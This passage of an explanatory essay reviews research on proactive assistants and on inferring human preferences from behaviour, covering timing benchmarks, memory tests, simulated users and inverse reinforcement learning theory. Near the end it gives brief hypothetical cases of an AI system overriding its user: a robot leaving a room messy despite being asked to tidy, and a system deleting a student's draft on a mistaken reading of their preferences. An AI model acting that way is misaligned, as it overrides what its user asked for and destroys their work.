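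They scored the entries with macro-F1. For any one decision, F1 combines precision (how many of the model's interruptions were right) with recall (how many of the necessary interruptions it made):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for interrupting and for staying silent. On the practice videos, a model that always stayed silent would score 0.31 and one that always interrupted would score 0.35. The best official result on the hidden videos was 0.7179, so the winning model had learned a good deal about timing but still made many mistakes.

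In *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026*, Umapathi (2026) describes how he built that winning entry. His first version chose the moment and wrote the remark in one step. It made only 146 of the 1,058 necessary interruptions, although every interruption it made was right. He then had the model answer only "yes" or "no" at each point and interrupt when the probability of "yes" passed a threshold. That raised macro-F1 from 0.45 to 0.70 on practice videos held back from training. Without a record of its own recent decisions, the model interrupted every time. A version with 27 billion parameters scored about the same as one with 4 billion.

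Two details of the challenge limit what we can conclude from the winning score. First, the organisers scored only the timing, so Umapathi filled in the remarks from a template, and a system could win without producing useful remarks. Second, results on familiar videos poorly predicted results on others. Extra training data that improved results on videos from a different dataset worsened results on the practice videos.

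The challenge is also unlike daily life in how often people want help. Its subjects had asked for guidance, and 54.3 per cent of the scored moments in the practice videos called for an interruption. How often an assistant's interruptions are right depends heavily on this figure, which statisticians call the base rate. If *p* is the share of moments when the person wants help, *s* the detector's sensitivity (the share of those moments that it catches) and *c* its specificity (the share of other moments when it stays silent), then:

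share of interruptions that are right = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c))

Suppose someone wants help in 2 per cent of moments, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. A 16-hour day contains 7,200 eight-second moments. The person wants help in 144 of them, and the detector catches about 130. It also interrupts in 5 per cent of the other 7,056, or about 350 times. It therefore interrupts every two minutes on average, and only about 27 per cent of its interruptions are correct. With the base rate in the EgoProactive videos, 96 per cent would be correct.

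Better sensitivity would barely change this. To make only ten false interruptions a day, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.86 per cent. In practice there would be somewhat fewer false interruptions, because neighbouring moments look alike, so errors would cluster, and a well-designed assistant would stop interrupting after being rebuffed. The 2 per cent is also assumed, not measured. But unless people want help far more often than that, an assistant that runs all day needs a much lower false-alarm rate than one that coaches somebody through a task.

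Conversation falls between the two. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, Talukder and Haque (2026) tested assistants that follow a conversation and can show the wearer a hint of one to three words, such as a name they are trying to remember. The conversations were in text form and partly synthetic, and about 12 per cent of the 28,058 pauses called for a hint. The published figures imply that when the main detector signalled that a hint was needed, the pause was suitable about three times in four. Only 24 per cent of the resulting hints exactly matched the expected one, and even with perfect timing only 30 per cent would have matched. Exact matching is a harsh standard, because it counts a synonym as wrong.

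Information about the wearer mattered more than model size. When the researchers removed the wearer's stored profile, the rate of exact matches fell by almost 25 percentage points, while using a larger model from the same family did not raise it.

Timing also becomes easier when the system knows which task the person is doing. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is an assistant for augmented-reality glasses that follows procedures such as making tea. It uses head movements to detect when the wearer's attention shifts, hand movements to estimate how far a step has progressed, and stored knowledge about the order of the steps. Steeping a tea bag looks much like putting it into the mug, but if the bag is already in, the wearer is probably steeping it. Its timing was up to 2.29 times as accurate as that of the systems it was compared with, and 90 per cent of the 20 participants in a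 user study found it useful. Knowing the order of the steps gives the system a strong prior about what the person will do next. An evening at home has no set order, and a language model's general knowledge of how people spend their evenings is a weaker prior.

### Needs that arise now and matter later

Some needs arise long before a person can act on them. For example, someone might finish the oat milk at breakfast and walk past a grocery shop two days later. Commercial assistants still rely largely on users to state such intentions. *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tries to infer them and a test called CPMBench.

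The test has 1,000 timelines, each made of 200 everyday events described in text, including what the person saw, what people said and what notifications arrived. On average, about 114 events separate the moment when a need arises from the moment when the system must decide whether to offer help. Each scenario comes in four versions. In the oat-milk example, they would be:

- The milk has run out and the person is passing a shop.
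- The milk has run out but there is no shop nearby.
- The milk ran out, but somebody has since bought more.
- The milk never ran out, and the person is passing a shop.

Only the first version calls for a reminder. A system will therefore fail if it mentions milk near every shop, or if it records the empty carton but not the new one.

ProMemAgent handles this by storing each event with situations in which it might become useful. For the empty carton, one such situation is being at a grocery shop. When a later event resolves the earlier one, it links the two. At each decision, it retrieves ten past events that fit the current situation, and a fairly small language model decides whether to speak.

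The researchers used an F1 score that counts an offer as correct only if it also contains the right help. ProMemAgent scored 75.2 out of 100, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4, which read the entire timeline, scored 65.5. GPT-5.4 gave the right help for more of the needs (77 per cent, against 67 per cent), but it also offered help in 24 per cent of cases that called for silence, compared with 4.3 per cent for ProMemAgent. When the researchers removed the links between events, ProMemAgent's false offers rose to 14.7 per cent, which shows that avoiding false offers depends heavily on knowing that a need has passed.

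The comparison favours ProMemAgent, which had trained on other scenarios from the same test, while GPT-5.4 had not. Familiar subject matter is not the only source of its advantage, since it still scored 74.0 on three categories of daily life that the researchers left out of its training. On a subset with real video and with audio in place of written descriptions, ProMemAgent's score dropped to 65.5 and GPT-5.4's to 55.2. Even a false-offer rate of 4.3 per cent would produce about 300 unwanted offers a day if the system checked every eight seconds. However, the test's silent cases were designed to invite offers, and most moments in a real day should be easier.

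All the people in these timelines are fictional. People wrote 100 of the scenarios, language models generated more from them, and people checked the results. In such a story, an empty carton means the character wants more oat milk because the author intended that, whereas a real person with an empty carton may have decided that they never liked it.

### Preferences in the background

An object that keeps appearing in someone's photos may point to a preference that outlasts their current goal. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CUE-Mem*, tested whether AI systems can pick up on such clues. They generated long chat histories for 20 fictional users, with 496 images and 2,228 audio clips. Some facts about each user were explicit, meaning that the user stated them or they were the main subject of a photo. Others appeared only in the background. For example, pet supplies might lie at the edge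 of several selfies, or a cat might miaow behind a voice message about something else. The systems then answered four-option questions, on which guessing would score 25 per cent.

Many AI memory systems convert images and sounds into written captions before storing them. Working from captions, the best system correctly answered 74.8 per cent of questions about explicit facts, but only 41.9 per cent of those about background clues. People who read the same captions scored 82.8 per cent on the background clues, so the captions contained most of the necessary information.

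With the original images and audio, the best system scored 51.4 per cent on background clues and people scored 54.2 per cent. The scores were close because people had trouble spotting small details in such a long history. When they saw only the relevant images and clips, people scored 87.9 per cent, while the better of the two models tested this way scored 65.8 per cent. The models had trouble both finding clues and interpreting them.

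More detailed captions helped preserve the clues and raised the average score for background clues from 26.9 to 46.4 per cent on questions that depended on images. But with more detail, the systems also found more false patterns, and they became 16.9 percentage points worse at declining to answer when the history did not contain enough evidence.

Hu and colleagues assigned each user's preferences, then planted clues for each preference in at least three scenes. The test can therefore measure whether a system recovers a planted preference, but not how often such clues mislead in real homes. Cat food in a kitchen may be for a flatmate's cat, and a guitar on the wall may be from a hobby its owner gave up years ago.

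### Learning from simulated people

Studies with real people are slow and expensive, so some researchers train assistants on simulated ones. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, had language models play 1,000 characters with different backgrounds and daily routines. The characters reacted to an assistant's offers, and the researchers sorted the preferences they expressed into five kinds:

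- when the assistant may interrupt
- which areas of life matter most
- how much control the user keeps
- how the assistant should phrase things
- how it should adapt to different surroundings

They then trained a small language model on these interactions. Before training, 14 per cent of its decisions to speak or stay silent matched what the simulated users found acceptable, and afterwards 82 per cent did.

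This success depended on which model played the users. With GPT-4.1, which the researchers had also used to build the training data, the timing score in a later test was 0.875. It fell to 0.546 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.404 with Llama-3.1-70B. The assistant had apparently learned when GPT-4.1's simulated users mind an interruption, and the other models simulated people differently. We can't tell from the simulations which model's users are most like real people. Adding more characters doesn't solve this problem. Timing improved when the number of characters rose from 10 to 100 but not from 100 to 1,000, perhaps because the new characters were too similar to the old ones.

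Xuan and colleagues also tested the assistant with 34 real people. Each participant looked at ten illustrated situations and chose between a personalised reply and a standard one. They preferred the personalised reply 62 per cent of the time. But the replies were personalised for fictional characters, not the participants, so this result suggests that the training made the replies more suitable in general, not that the assistant had worked out what the participants liked.

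A second experiment did adapt the assistant to the same participants. Those who used the adaptive version rated it higher on average for trust, comfort and satisfaction than others rated a version that never changed. With only about 11 people in each group, the difference is only suggestive. The assistant also learned from ratings and comments that people gave after each interaction, so it had much more information than passive sensing would provide.

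### From goals to preferences

If a future model could name every momentary goal correctly, sensor data would be far more useful. In the 2 a.m. example, the record would show that the resident came down for cheesecake one night and for insulin on another, instead of only that the fridge door opened and her heart rate was raised. That would prevent some serious mistakes, and a long list of such goals would be better evidence about her preferences than the raw data.

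However, it would still be a list of goals. To infer a preference, an observer also needs to know what else the person could have chosen, and whether she would choose the same way elsewhere. WAGIBench cannot test this, because each history comes from one person in one environment. A model that predicts white noise at bedtime may have learned only that this person plays white noise in this bedroom. If she really prefers to sleep with some background sound, she might switch on a fan in a hotel room or leave the window open to the street. A test of preferences would have to include new situations. Meta's researchers suggest that later versions of the history should cover preferences, such as whether the user is vegetarian.

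The source of the right answers matters too:

| Test | Whose behaviour the model interprets | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| WAGIBench | Participants acting out scripts | The script |
| EgoProactive | People carrying out tasks on video | Annotations supplied with the videos |
| CPMBench | Fictional people | The scenario |
| CUE-Mem | Fictional people | A generated user profile |
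| Persona training | Language models playing people | The language models' reactions |

A high score on these tests mostly shows that a model agrees with an author, an annotator or another model. Agreement is a reasonable standard for momentary goals, which outsiders often identify correctly, as the human results on WAGIBench show. It is a weaker standard for preferences, because many different preferences can fit the same goal. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists long-term personal memory and proactive help among the open research challenges.

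Researchers would have more convincing evidence if they followed real people for months, tested whether the system could predict their choices in situations it had not seen, and asked them afterwards whether they were glad of its help. Asking matters because a system might correctly predict that the resident will go back to the fridge tomorrow night, even if she hopes to stay in bed.

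## Would perfect records of behaviour be enough?

Perfect records of behaviour would not be enough to establish what a person prefers, because many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour. If the sensors never failed and the recordings never ended, a system could record exactly what the resident in the kitchen does in every situation, including how often she eats at night when she is tired, ill or has guests, but it could not determine which reward function is hers. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, and some disappears once she is observed in different surroundings. Removing the rest requires assumptions about people, however long she is observed.

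### Different rewards, same behaviour

The simplest example is a reward function that gives zero to everything. If nothing the resident did made any difference to her, any behaviour would be optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal, and the zero function always belongs to it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions "silly", and researchers discard them. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. That gives a usable answer, but the zero function fits the records just as well, so the researchers have to supply the rule for choosing.

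Other reward functions look sensible and still give the wrong picture. Suppose the resident is lying awake. She can stay in bed and fall asleep, or go down to the kitchen, where she either eats cheesecake or leaves it before going to sleep. A reward that comes one step later counts for 90 per cent as much, which means that the discount factor, γ, is 0.9. Here are two reward functions she might have:

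| Action | Reward A | Added | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in bed | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Go down to the kitchen | −1 | +9 | 8 |
| Eat the cheesecake, then sleep | 5 | −10 | −5 |
| Leave the cheesecake, then sleep | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Under A, staying in bed is worth 2 and going down to eat is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, so she goes down and eats. Under B, staying in bed is also worth 2 and going down to eat is worth 8 + 0.9 × (−5) = 3.5, so she behaves the same way every night. But under A she puts up with the stairs to get the cheesecake, whereas under B she enjoys the trip and dislikes the cheesecake, though she would dislike leaving it even more.

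B comes from A by a general recipe. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and add γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each move from a state *s* to the next state *s′*. In this example the kitchen has a potential of 10, and being awake in bed and being asleep both have 0. Entering the kitchen therefore adds 0.9 × 10 = 9, and leaving it subtracts 10. Over a whole night, starting in state *s*₀, the additions cancel:

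[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + … = −Φ(*s*₀)

Only the potential of the starting state remains. It is the same whatever she does next, so it cannot change which course of action is best. Programmers use this method, called reward shaping, to give a learning machine hints without changing its task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that it always preserves the best behaviour, and that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other change is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment.

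Economists face a similar limit when they study purchases. Afriat's theorem gives a test of whether someone's purchases at known prices could come from maximising a consistent utility function (the economists' counterpart of a reward function). A shopper fails if she buys cake on a day when soup costs no more, then soup on a day when cake is cheaper. If she passes, the theorem yields a whole set of utility functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) explains that any increasing transformation of a function in the set fits equally well, so a single best estimate is not useful. The set can still help predict what she will buy next.

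### When the ambiguity matters

Whether an assistant needs the exact reward function depends on what the assistant will use it for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise test. Let *f*(*R*) be the data that a reward function *R* would produce, and *g*(*R*) be what the system needs to work out, such as the best action. If the true reward function is *R\**, the data is good enough when every *R* with *f*(*R*) = *f*(*R\**) also has *g*(*R*) = *g*(*R\**). In other words, the reward functions that fit the data can differ in any way that doesn't change what the system needs to work out. A and B are equally good for recommending the best action in the resident's present house.

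Suppose someone locks the kitchen door, so that going down only brings her back to bed, still awake. Under A, a trip is now worth −1, so she should stay in bed. Under B, a trip was worth 8 before the door was locked. In every earlier record, setting out for the kitchen led to arriving there, so the system cannot tell which of the two she values. If it assigns the 8 to setting out, it will predict that she goes up and down the stairs all night.

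Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a reward can depend on both an action and its outcome, then even unlimited behavioural data from one environment can't be used to infer anything about the action's average reward wherever a new environment changes the odds of its outcomes. This is a problem for a proactive assistant, because its purpose is to change things. Once it starts bringing the resident food upstairs, she no longer lives in the environment where it learned about her.

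Mistakes can make behaviour more informative. If a resident always chose the better option, her choices would show which one it was, but not how much better it was. If she sometimes chose the worse one, and did so more often when the two were close in value, the frequency of her mistakes could also indicate the size of the difference. Under one common rule, Boltzmann rationality, the odds of choosing one option over another grow exponentially with the difference in value. With the rule's usual scaling factor set to 1 and a difference of 1.5, as in the example, she would go downstairs on about 82 per cent of nights. An observer who knew the rule could work backwards from 82 per cent to 1.5. But if her mistakes follow some other pattern, the same calculation gives a precise but wrong answer.

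### Watching the same person elsewhere

Observing the resident on a night when the door was locked would help distinguish A from B. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) counts how much a single environment leaves undetermined. If there are *n* states and *k* possible actions in each, a reward function consists of *n* × *k* numbers. Perfect knowledge of the resident's behaviour supplies only *k* − 1 independent numbers for each state, because the probabilities of her actions must add up to 1. That leaves *n* numbers undetermined, one per state, however long the recording runs.

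Behaviour doesn't determine the long-run value of being in each state. An observer can choose any values for the states and find a reward function that fits both those values and the behaviour. The underlying difficulty is distinguishing between what someone gets from an action now and what she expects it to lead to.

Cao and colleagues proved that if the same reward function drives behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two sufficiently informative discount factors, an observer can recover that function up to a constant. The constant does not matter because adding the same amount to every reward does not change any choice.

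Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an easy way to check whether two environments are different enough. The two sets of behaviour give a system of linear equations in 2*n* unknowns, the long-run values of the *n* states in each environment. The observer can recover the reward function if and only if the system's matrix has rank 2*n* − 1, which leaves one degree of freedom. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the matrix had the necessary rank of 35 every time. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, changing how often a random step replaced the intended one made the environments different enough.

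Daily life makes inference harder because it contains things that people cannot influence. Rolland and colleagues prove that if any part of the situation changes independently of both the person's actions and the rest of the situation, as the weather does, the reward function cannot be identified from any number of environments or people. The resident cannot make it rain, so how much she likes or dislikes the rain itself has no effect on her choices. Using an umbrella shows that she would rather not get wet, which is a different preference.

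For many purposes this gap is harmless. In a simulated grid with wind, Rolland and colleagues could not recover the reward function from any number of experts, but four were enough to work out the best behaviour under any other wind pattern. The gap matters when a system can control something that the person cannot. If a neighbour's pump runs at night whatever the resident does, her behaviour may show how she copes with the noise but not how much she would value silence, which a building system would need to estimate if it could switch the pump off.

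An observer can also limit the possible reward functions in advance. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity fluctuated for reasons outside its control. The firm's behaviour alone did not determine its reward function, but the researchers could recover the function's weights exactly when they assumed it was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment). An accountant can supply such a list for a firm, but a list for a person would itself be a large claim about what she cares about. If it omitted companionship, the observer could not infer from any amount of data that she was lonely.

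These results also require that the reward function stay the same across environments and that people choose according to a known rule. Under the rule that Cao and Rolland use, people maximise their reward plus a bonus for varying their actions. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that humans do not follow this idealised model. They show that the results hold for a wider family of rules, but leave open whether any of these rules describes real behaviour better.

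### The same behaviour from opposite wishes

The most serious problem arises when the observer does not know how a person's preferences turn into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. It includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and lapses, and corresponds to the human model that an observer has to assume. They then suppose that the observer has perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the person does in every situation. Further observation would teach this observer nothing, because it can already predict everything the person will do.

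Any planner and reward function that together produce the observed behaviour are a possible explanation of it. For a resident who eats cheesecake at night, the possible explanations include these three:

| How she chooses | Her reward function | What it implies for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| She picks whatever gives her the most reward | 1 for what she actually does, 0 for anything else | Help her to the cheesecake |
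| She perversely picks whatever gives her the least | −1 for what she actually does, 0 for anything else | Keep the cheesecake away from her |
| She acts as she does whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | It makes no difference |

All three explanations predict every bite correctly. The planner in the last row ignores rewards, so it would fit any other reward function too, and behaviour alone therefore does not rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

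An obvious reply is that two of these explanations are absurd and that a sensible system would prefer simpler ones. Scientists do this all the time, and the principle, Occam's razor, rescues many other kinds of inference from similar objections. Most of the paper is about why it fails here. As their measure of simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The argument then has four steps:

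1. Any explanation must be able to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler than a bare description of that behaviour.
2. Each of the three explanations in the table consists of that bare description plus a very short instruction, such as "reward whatever she does". They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. The explanation that people would find reasonable contains more information. It has to specify how much the resident likes cheesecake, how much she values sleep, and how far tiredness and habit lead her astray on different nights.
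4. A preference for simplicity will therefore favour the explanations in the table over the reasonable one.

Reversing both the planner and the reward function causes a further problem, because the reversed explanation fits the behaviour equally well and is almost exactly as simple. If the reasonable explanation is that the resident mostly pursues what she likes, with some lapses, the reversed one is that she mostly pursues what she dislikes, with the same lapses.

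The third step is the most open to challenge, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Their main evidence is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for goods changed after they thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of somebody's behaviour would have to include the size of such effects for that person. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. A short, general theory of human error could overturn this step, but nobody has found one yet.

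The choice of programming language matters too, because a contrived language could make the reasonable explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that in any ordinary language the extra instructions in the second step would be brief. They also argue that measures of simplicity that penalise slow programs do not solve the problem either.

Watching the person in more places no longer helps, because the same three explanations still fit the longer description of her behaviour. For example, if she leaves the cheesecake alone at her sister's house, she gets a reward of 1 for leaving it there under the first explanation.

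### Christiano's easier problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a similar difficulty, which he calls the "easy goal inference problem". The problem assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this version easy because it removes all the practical obstacles, but he still considers it unsolved.

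Christiano's reason is that people want such a system to do better than a human expert. It could match the expert by copying, but to do better it has to identify which parts of human behaviour are mistakes. The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, but even a perfectly accurate model of the resident would predict her lapses without marking them as lapses. Christiano also doubts that describing how people depart from rationality would be any easier than describing human behaviour as a whole.

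Christiano asks only for a reasonable approximation of human preferences, rather than exact identification. He accepts that simple models of human error work well enough in narrow tasks where people mostly do what they are trying to do, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would for running a company or designing a city. Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour is not enough to infer preferences, even when combined with a preference for simpler explanations. Their result leaves open how well a system could do with a few good assumptions about people.

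### Looking inside the head, or around the room

Both arguments concern what people do, but sensors can also record what happens in the body and perhaps the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which this would help. Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win money and think, based on her cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but the rewards are exact opposites. An observer who could see whether she was relying on her cards or on Bob's behaviour could tell which reward she was pursuing.

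This works in the example because Alice's reasoning is presented as a program with labelled variables, but brains have no such labels. To interpret a pattern of brain activity as an estimate of Bob's hand, researchers would first have to learn what such patterns mean, and their usual evidence for that is what people do and say.

The state in which people leave their surroundings is also evidence of what they prefer. The example of the unbroken vase comes from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), which starts from the observation that people have usually already arranged a room to suit themselves. The paper's algorithm considers what a person with each possible reward function might have done before the robot arrived, and favours the reward functions under which the room would probably look as it does now.

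*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) proposes that we can infer what people want from the effort they have made. An intact vase in someone's path suggests that she cares about it, because otherwise she would probably have knocked it over by now. A basket of apples beside a tree suggests that someone wanted apples, because someone had to pick them. Dust on the vase is much weaker evidence, since dust settles whatever the owner wants.

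The method learns a surprising amount from a single snapshot, but the 2019 experiments used small simulated worlds where the robot already knew the consequences of every action. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later extended the method to more complex simulated robots and had the algorithm learn the consequences of actions for itself. The original version learned little about a vase far from where the person usually walked, because she would rarely have broken it whether or not she cared about it. The algorithm may also infer that a messy room should be left messy, even when the owner has asked the robot to tidy up. The researchers handled such conflicts by adding the inferred reward to the one they had specified.

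The method also assumes that the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule, so it still faces the problem of the unknown planner. If the resident always did the opposite of what she wanted, an intact vase would mean that she wanted it broken.

### Where the missing assumptions might come from

Nobody takes that last possibility seriously, and people guess each other's wishes fairly well every day. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because they include views about which preferences are plausible and what counts as a mistake. The result therefore shows that a machine needs such assumptions from somewhere, not that inferring preferences is hopeless.

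Text is a promising source of information about preferences. Novels, advice columns and family arguments are full of people explaining why somebody did something they later regretted, and a record of fridge openings lacks this kind of judgement. A language model trained on enough of this material could learn that people often eat cake because they like it, sometimes eat it despite resolving not to, and almost never eat it because they want to do something they hate.

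In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had already made a lot of progress towards this. When people described a situation to it, it could usually judge which outcomes humans would find good or bad. He took this as evidence against earlier writers on AI risk who had expected it to be extremely difficult to specify human values in a form a machine could use. Some of those writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand what people want. They think the hard part is making a system that acts on that understanding.

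The reply is a serious objection to the idea that language models have solved the problem of making AI safe. It is a weaker objection to using one to interpret sensor data, because for that the model first has to understand people. Recent evidence on how well models do this is mixed. In tests by Veerabadran and colleagues, the best model was nearly as good as people at picking a wearer's goal from a list of quite different options, so its assumptions about everyday situations were close to theirs. But in experiments by Hu and colleagues, models were clearly worse than people at interpreting background clues about a user's preferences, even when given only the relevant images and clips.

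Language models also differ from one another. The assistant that Xuan and colleagues trained on users simulated by GPT-4.1 timed its offers much worse when other models simulated the users. If all the models had learned the same human assumptions about when an interruption is welcome, its timing should have worsened less. People differ too, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently. A model trained on text from one culture may therefore misread someone from another.

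Even excellent assumptions about people in general may be wrong about a particular person, and more recordings may not correct them. Suppose a language model is initially 60 per cent confident that the resident enjoys eating at night, 39 per cent that she is failing to keep a resolution, and 1 per cent that she is being perverse. If all three explanations predict her behaviour equally well, Bayesian inference leaves these figures unchanged, however many nights are recorded.

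Evidence can favour one explanation over another only if their predictions about it differ. Once a system sets aside the perverse explanation and assumes that people who enjoy a habit rarely make it harder for themselves, a padlock on the biscuit tin is strong evidence that she is trying to stop. Asking her might also work, if the system also makes reasonable assumptions about how her answer relates to what she wants.

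## What if people do not act on their preferences?

People often fail to act on their preferences, so a system that learns from behaviour needs a model of people that separates their preferences from their habits, lapses and misunderstandings. Most methods use a very simple model, in which people usually choose the better option and their mistakes are random. If the mistakes follow a pattern instead, the system may infer that someone wants the opposite of what they actually want.

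### Random mistakes

The standard model is Boltzmann rationality, the rule that let an observer in the previous section work backwards from how often the resident went downstairs to how much she valued it. It gives the probability that a person in state *s* takes action *a*:

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β × Q(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β × Q(*s*, *b*))

Q(*s*, *a*) is the value of the action, which is its immediate reward plus the rewards the person can expect afterwards. The sum covers every available action *b*, so that the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best action.

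With only two options, the formula reduces to a relationship between how often the person chooses each one and how much more they value it:

ln(P(first) / P(second)) = β × (value of first − value of second)

The rule makes sense for close decisions, where people have little to lose by choosing the worse option. But it implies that a person values most whatever they choose most often.

### Habits

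Suppose the resident's kitchen has a tin of biscuits and a bowl of fruit, and she takes biscuits on 70 per cent of nights. With β set to 1, the difference in value is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of biscuits.

Now suppose that on half the nights she is barely awake and reaches for the tin out of habit. In 100 nights, she takes biscuits on 70, and on 50 of those she does so out of habit. She makes a real choice on the other 50 nights and takes biscuits on 20 of them, or 40 per cent. The difference in value is then ln(0.4 / 0.6), or about −0.41, so she prefers fruit.

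The result depends on how many nights the observer attributes to habit:

| Nights of habit | Biscuits when she really chooses | Inferred difference in value | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | +0.85 | Biscuits |
| 20% | 62.5% | +0.51 | Biscuits |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | Neither |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 | Fruit |
| 60% | 25% | −1.10 | Fruit |

Every row predicts biscuits on 70 per cent of nights, so a longer record of the same kind would not show which row is right.

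A different kind of observation might show whether the resident is choosing biscuits or taking them out of habit. If the biscuits were stale for a month, she would probably switch to fruit on nights when she was choosing, and carry on as before on nights when she was acting out of habit. If she still took biscuits half the time, habit would be a good explanation. This test assumes that she dislikes stale biscuits and that taste does not affect her habits.

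Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning and combining preferences, calls the difficulty of working backwards from behaviour to preferences the "inversion problem". In its example, a smart pantry infers that someone prefers Doritos because she repeatedly takes them, but she would rather eat healthier food and gives in when they are there. The chapter also mentions studies in which doctors' prescribing changed systematically over the day as they grew tired, so a system that treated all their decisions alike would mistake fatigue for medical judgement.

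### Temptation and false beliefs

Once someone has described a bias, programmers can build it into their model of a person. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for a form of impatience called hyperbolic discounting. Their first example is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model can predict this person's smoking accurately and still be wrong about what they value.

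Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of something *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures how impatient the person is. If *k* is 1, someone offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 110 / 2 = 55 and takes the $100. If the same offers are 30 and 31 days away, they compare 100 / 31 = 3.2 with 110 / 32 = 3.4 and plan to wait for the $110. But when the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

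Evans and colleagues call people "sophisticated" if they foresee that they will act against their preferences, and "naive" if they don't. A naive resident buys biscuits for guests and eats them at 2 a.m., while a sophisticated one doesn't buy them. Both may be equally keen to stop eating at night.

To infer preferences along with these weaknesses, the researchers wrote a program that considers many possible people. Each has certain preferences, beliefs about the world, a degree of impatience and an amount of random error, and is either a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated one, or not one at all. The program uses Bayesian inference to estimate how probable each person is, given the observed actions.

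The researchers tested the program on a simple map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and branches of a doughnut chain. In three trips, a fictional walker ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by a long detour that avoided a doughnut shop. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts and could explain the detour only as a random error. The new program gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café, because a sophisticated person who wanted to avoid temptation would have a reason to take the detour. That probability rose when they made large random errors less likely in the prior.

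The researchers then asked 50 people what they thought the walker preferred, and 54 per cent chose the café. The figures are close, and Evans and colleagues take this as support for the program. But 27 people out of 50 is hardly different from an even split, so the experiment mainly shows that people found the trips ambiguous too.

In two other experiments, people were asked to explain individual trips. In one, 120 people first saw evidence that the walker liked the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation for a stop at the doughnut shop, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for a detour. In the other, people saw no such evidence and more often suggested false beliefs or ordinary preferences. For example, the walker might not have known that a nearer doughnut shop was open. The program's three most probable types of explanation matched the three that people gave most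 often.

These results show that explicit models of bias can reproduce some everyday judgements about other people. However, the results measure how well the program agrees with onlookers, and Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for further work. The program can also find only the biases its programmers included. They did not include habit, so the program might attribute the resident's biscuits to temptation and misjudge how to help her.

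### Learning biases from data

Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, researchers have tried to learn them from behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A system that assumed that the student strongly prefers immediate rewards might infer that they enjoy writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they could write it again.

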